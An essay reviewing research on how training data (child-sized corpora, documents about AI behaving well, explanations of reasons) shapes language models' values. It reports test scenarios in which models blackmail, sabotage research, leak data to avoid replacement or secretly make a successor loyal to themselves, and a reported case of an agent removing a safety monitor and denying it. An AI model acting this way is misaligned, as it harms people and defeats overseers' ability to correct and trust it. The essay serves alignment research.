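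In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that imitation can't produce superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build up new sciences, they would need some way of deciding which ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate, so Byrnes thinks they would have to select ideas by whether they achieve goals. Over time, the influence of human text would fade and this selection would determine more and more of what the models did. He expects that either language models will change in this way or another kind of AI will overtake them, and that the result will be ruthless in both cases unless somebody has solved the reward problem.

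One commenter pointed out that people have made this kind of progress while remaining mostly decent to one another, and argued that a model that imitated people well enough should also imitate how they invent things, with the same social instincts. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate how they learned it, at least not well enough to apply that process to a subject missing from the training data.

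Even if he is right about that, the kindness wouldn't necessarily disappear. Reinforcement learning would start from a model that already behaves much like a decent person, and it might improve the model's methods without changing its aims. In experiments by Ji and colleagues, models drifted back toward tendencies from pretraining, which suggests that early training can be hard to erase. But those results don't show what happens when reinforcement learning makes up most of a model's training, the situation Byrnes has in mind.

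## What would a child-sized diet cost, and what are the alternatives?

Language models learn most of what they know about people from enormous amounts of text. Training them on only as much language as a child encounters would remove most of that knowledge, along with some of the easiest ways to teach them values.

### Teaching without training

People can often get a large language model to follow a norm without training it. They can write "ask before you use other people's things" in the prompt, or describe a few cases with the right answers, and the model will usually apply the lesson for the rest of the conversation. Researchers call this in-context learning. It leaves the network's weights unchanged, so someone who notices a misunderstanding can correct it by explaining the rule again.

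Entrants to BabyLM had to fine-tune their models for some of the language tests, which took a lot of computing, so in 2025 the organizers checked whether they could put the questions in a prompt instead. Charpentier and colleagues report that they had to keep the fine-tuning, because models trained on so little text did not learn robustly from a prompt. A teacher would therefore have to fine-tune such a model for every new lesson. She couldn't rely on stating the rule, so the result would depend much more on which rule the model took from her examples.

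It is less clear how much text in-context learning requires. Charpentier and colleagues cite research from 2022 by Olsson and colleagues, who linked the ability to attention heads that copy from earlier text. By the organizers' account, these heads appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is roughly 19 to 38 times the larger BabyLM corpus. But Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give the range from the same research as 1 to 3 billion, and their own experiments suggest that there is no fixed threshold. They found that the number of tokens a model needs before the heads appear is about

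$$N = 574{,}000 \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38}$$

where $B$ is the number of passages the model processes before each adjustment of its weights and $C$ is the length of each passage in tokens. The size of the model made no significant difference. With 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about 820 million tokens. The BabyLM organizers trained their own GPT-2 on 16 passages of 512 tokens at a time, which gives only about 35 million, so it should have formed copying heads early in its first pass through the 100-million-word corpus.

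If so, a lack of copying heads doesn't explain why the BabyLM models learned so poorly from prompts. Aoyama and colleagues mention other research that attributes learning from examples in a prompt to a different set of heads, which may need more data. A better training method might let models develop this ability from as little data as a child gets, but until somebody finds one, training on that little data will weaken it.

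### Losing track of the scooter

A model also has to follow what is happening before it can apply a norm. It has little chance of working out who owns a scooter, for example, if it can't remember who put what where. Yang and colleagues list the scores of ten leading models on the 10-million-word track of the 2026 challenge, including two that their AI research system developed. The models got between 67 and 73 percent on the main grammar test, where guessing would get 50, and between 36 and 41 percent on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would get 37.5. On a test of keeping track of objects as people moved them around, they got between 17 and 29 percent. Guessing would get 20 if that test still offers five answers, as the 2025 version did.

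A bigger network doesn't make up for the missing text. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, trained networks with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on between 10 and 100 million words. Larger networks always fitted the training text better, but beyond a certain size they often did no better on the tests, or did worse. The best size depended on the ability being tested. Grammar scores levelled off early as networks grew, but with more training text, larger networks kept getting better at tests of what properties things have.

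Gülbahar and colleagues also tried passing each word through the same layers many times, which adds computation without adding parameters. On 10 million words of text, this raised the average score on three tests from 45.1 to 46.2 percent. Such improvements are useful but tiny compared with the gains from training on much more text.

### Do larger models judge more like people?

Large text collections contain much of what people have written about right and wrong, from court rulings to arguments about chores. If models learn moral judgment from this text, those that learn more from it should agree with people more.

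Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of language models with between 270 million and a trillion parameters. He used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected 40 million human decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. For each model, he measured how strongly nine factors affected its choices, such as people's ages and whether they were crossing legally. He then calculated the distance $D$ between the model's nine numbers and people's. It fell slowly as the number of parameters $S$ grew:

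$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times as large was about 21 percent closer to people, since $10^{-0.10} \approx 0.79$. Halving the distance would require a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reasoned at length before answering were closer to people than others of similar size, especially among the smaller models.

Other comparisons give conflicting results on the effect of scale. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) reports that most models differ from ordinary people in how they weigh the greater good. Their answers are more opposed to harming one person to help others and more supportive of caring equally about everyone. Larger models' answers were closer to people's views. But Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared models with a nationally representative sample of people on a broader set of moral concerns and found that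 the differences grew as the models became more capable.

Size also made little difference to how models justify their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) sorts their explanations into stages of moral development. Most adults are at stage 4, but the models' explanations clustered at the highest stages. Some models used highest-stage reasoning to justify a choice typical of a much lower stage. The paper suggests that alignment training teaches models to sound morally mature without the development that produces maturity in people.

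These results needn't contradict one another, because a model could match people's judgments about car crashes and differ from them on loyalty or purity. All four studies compared finished models, so they can't isolate the effect of data: larger models usually train on more text, and they often get different training afterwards. Takemoto's results give some reason to expect a small model with little training to agree with people less, but they don't show how it would extend a norm it had just learned.

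### Adding one percent

A developer could also keep the large training set and change a small part of it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues tested whether what a model reads about AI affects how it behaves. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One version got ordinary text, and another got text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus machine-written documents, such as news stories, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision. These documents made up about 1 percent of the total, and they showed the AI behaving well for one version and badly for the other.

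The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The added documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios but none of the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any fine-tuning:

| Pretraining text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
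|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The good examples often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, whereas the filtered text rarely showed an AI facing such a decision. This is a mild reason to doubt proposals to restrict a model's text by age, since a child's books and conversations rarely cover these decisions either.

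The effect also survived fine-tuning, in which all four versions got identical chatbot training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with ordinary pretraining still chose the harmful action 34 percent of the time in the covered scenarios, compared with 9 percent for the version whose pretraining included text about AI behaving well. The version whose pretraining included text about AI behaving badly also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

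The results for the other scenarios show that the model generalized the lesson beyond the cases in the documents. But every scenario came from writing about AI safety and was a short question with two answers. The documents also didn't prevent emergent misalignment like that in the insecure-code experiment. They seem to have changed the model's predictions of how an AI will act, but not how broadly it generalizes from bad training examples.

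The average score on seven tests of general ability fell modestly, from 49 to 45 percent when the researchers added good examples throughout pretraining and to 47 percent when they added them only near the end. They trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

### Teaching the reasons

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including honesty and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company is exploring new training methods to help models learn the values, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), but it hasn't shared results yet. It admits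 that its models don't fully live up to the document. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI had said a week earlier that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Anthropic has published results on one such method, teaching a model the reasons behind good behaviour. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like the lesson with the twelve scenes. They fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for either affordable things or American things. Before the fine-tuning, they had trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that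 explained them by American values.

Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese lesson, so the models weren't just repeating what they had read. This is the clearest demonstration that earlier training data can determine which value a model takes from an ambiguous lesson. It suggests that a model could learn the ownership rule from the twelve scenes if it first read documents explaining why people should decide what happens to their own belongings, though the developer would still have to know which value to explain.

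Li and colleagues also tested a more serious case, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and could prevent this through a harmful act, such as leaking company data. They trained two 32-billion-parameter models on documents explaining why they should not cling to their own existence or goals, then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations that reflected those principles. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning reduced the rates to 48 and 14 percent.

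With the documents, the models also needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same level of good behaviour. Humanlike biases are supposed to reduce the need for examples in this way. The documents added only 41 million tokens of text, less than half the larger BabyLM budget. But one of the models did about as well without them when it was fine-tuned on up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning.

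To test whether the reasons were responsible or more detailed rules would have worked too, Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with two longer versions. One added explanations, and the other added enough sub-rules to match the explanations in length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations were better at stopping a model from twisting its rules to justify harm. One model did this 20 percent of the time with bare rules, 12 percent with sub-rules and 2 percent with explanations.

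### Good advice

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried similar methods on Anthropic's own models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it did so after different kinds of fine-tuning:

| Fine-tuning | Amount | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
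| Refusing to do harm in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusing, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right behaviour had surprisingly little effect when they didn't include much reasoning. The advice examples worked best for the amount of data, although they looked the least like the test. In them, the person asking faced the dilemma and the model only had to give advice. They also led to better behaviour in a broader automated assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Harmful actions rose to 19 percent without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely.

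Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem came from a gap in the earlier safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats. In an unfamiliar situation, the model behaved as pretraining, perhaps on science fiction, had taught it to expect an AI to behave. This resembles Christiano's worry about wrong priors. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AI characters, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent. They aren't sure what the stories needed to contain.

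Children aren't usually taught this way, since parents rarely spell out their reasons. A developer who writes the reasons down supplies what a model may not infer by itself. But the explanations use concepts that the models had already learned from vast amounts of text. A model trained on only 100 million words might not have learned those concepts well enough to benefit.

Neither research team compared how its models generalize with how people do. That comparison matters less to a developer who mainly wants to convey intended values than it would to a psychologist. The teams' tests measure how often a model avoids particular kinds of harm, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their model might still behave badly in other situations.

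### Would an early childhood last?

A mixed design could start with a child-sized stage and continue with ordinary pretraining. Mueller and Linzen suggested something similar, and the model would lose little ability because it would still train on the large corpus. But the first stage would be a tiny part of the training data. A hundred million words is roughly 130 million tokens, or about 0.02 percent of the training text used in *Alignment Pretraining*.

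The best evidence that an early diet can have a lasting effect comes from vision. Lu and colleagues' network kept relying on shape after its training images changed from blurry to clear. The evidence from language is less encouraging. The bias that McCoy and Griffiths gave their network made little difference to its predictions once it had trained on 8.6 million words.

Tice and colleagues tested timing, though not with childlike text. They added the good examples throughout pretraining in one model and only at the very end in another. After fine-tuning, the first model chose the harmful action 13.2 percent of the time and the second 15.2 percent, although the second was trained on only about a tenth as many of the examples. Starting early therefore brought little extra benefit. They didn't test a model that got the examples only at the start, so the comparison doesn't show whether the effect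 of early examples would last through hundreds of billions of tokens of other text.

Later training doesn't always erase what a model learned earlier. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, the benefits of documents about Anthropic's principles lasted through reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The experiments don't address Byrnes's worry, which is about reinforcement learning that rewards success at other tasks.

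A model can also retain only part of a lesson. Yang and colleagues found that, in controlled tasks, a model could recover its performance on familiar examples after further training but still fail to apply what it had learned to new ones. After ordinary pretraining, a model might likewise still answer correctly about toys but no longer apply the ownership rule to the scooter. Testing it only on the original twelve scenes would not reveal this failure.

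Researchers could test this by extending the controlled-rearing experiment with the twelve scenes. After their different first stages, both copies of the network would train on the same large corpus. At intervals, the researchers would pause training, duplicate each network, teach the duplicates the twelve scenes, and ask them about the scooter. If the duplicates gave different answers at first but the same answers after 10 billion tokens, the effect of the early diet would have worn off.

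### The options compared

Some options in the table don't involve childlike data. Prior distillation gives a network better starting weights, tuning to similarity judgments adjusts how the network represents things, and imitative generalization has people choose the rule. Where nobody has tested an option on values, the table gives the nearest evidence.

| Option | What it changes | Evidence that it alters value generalization | Cost in ability |
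|---|---|---|---|
| Child-sized amount of text | Budget | Untested on values; models with small budgets preferred surface rules in grammar | High: poor learning from prompts and little common sense |
| Childlike text in the same amount | Kind of data | Untested on values; it changed which rule for questions a model learned | Uncertain; some childlike text lowers test scores |
| Childlike text first, then ordinary pretraining | Kind of data and order | Untested on values; an early visual diet had a lasting effect on shape bias | Probably very low |
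| Prior distillation | Learner | Untested on values; it helped networks learn artificial languages from fewer examples | Low |
| Tuning to human similarity judgments | Learner | Agents given more humanlike similarities chose better among new actions | Probably low; most image tests improved |
| Imitative generalization | Who chooses the rule | Untested | Unknown, and a lot of human work |
| Documents about AI behaving well | Kind of data | Harmful choices fell from 40 to 6 percent in scenarios the documents didn't cover, but emergent misalignment remained | 2 to 4 points on tests of ability |
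| Documents and examples that explain reasons | Kind of data and order | The same lesson taught different values; harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model | Probably low, since it adds little text |
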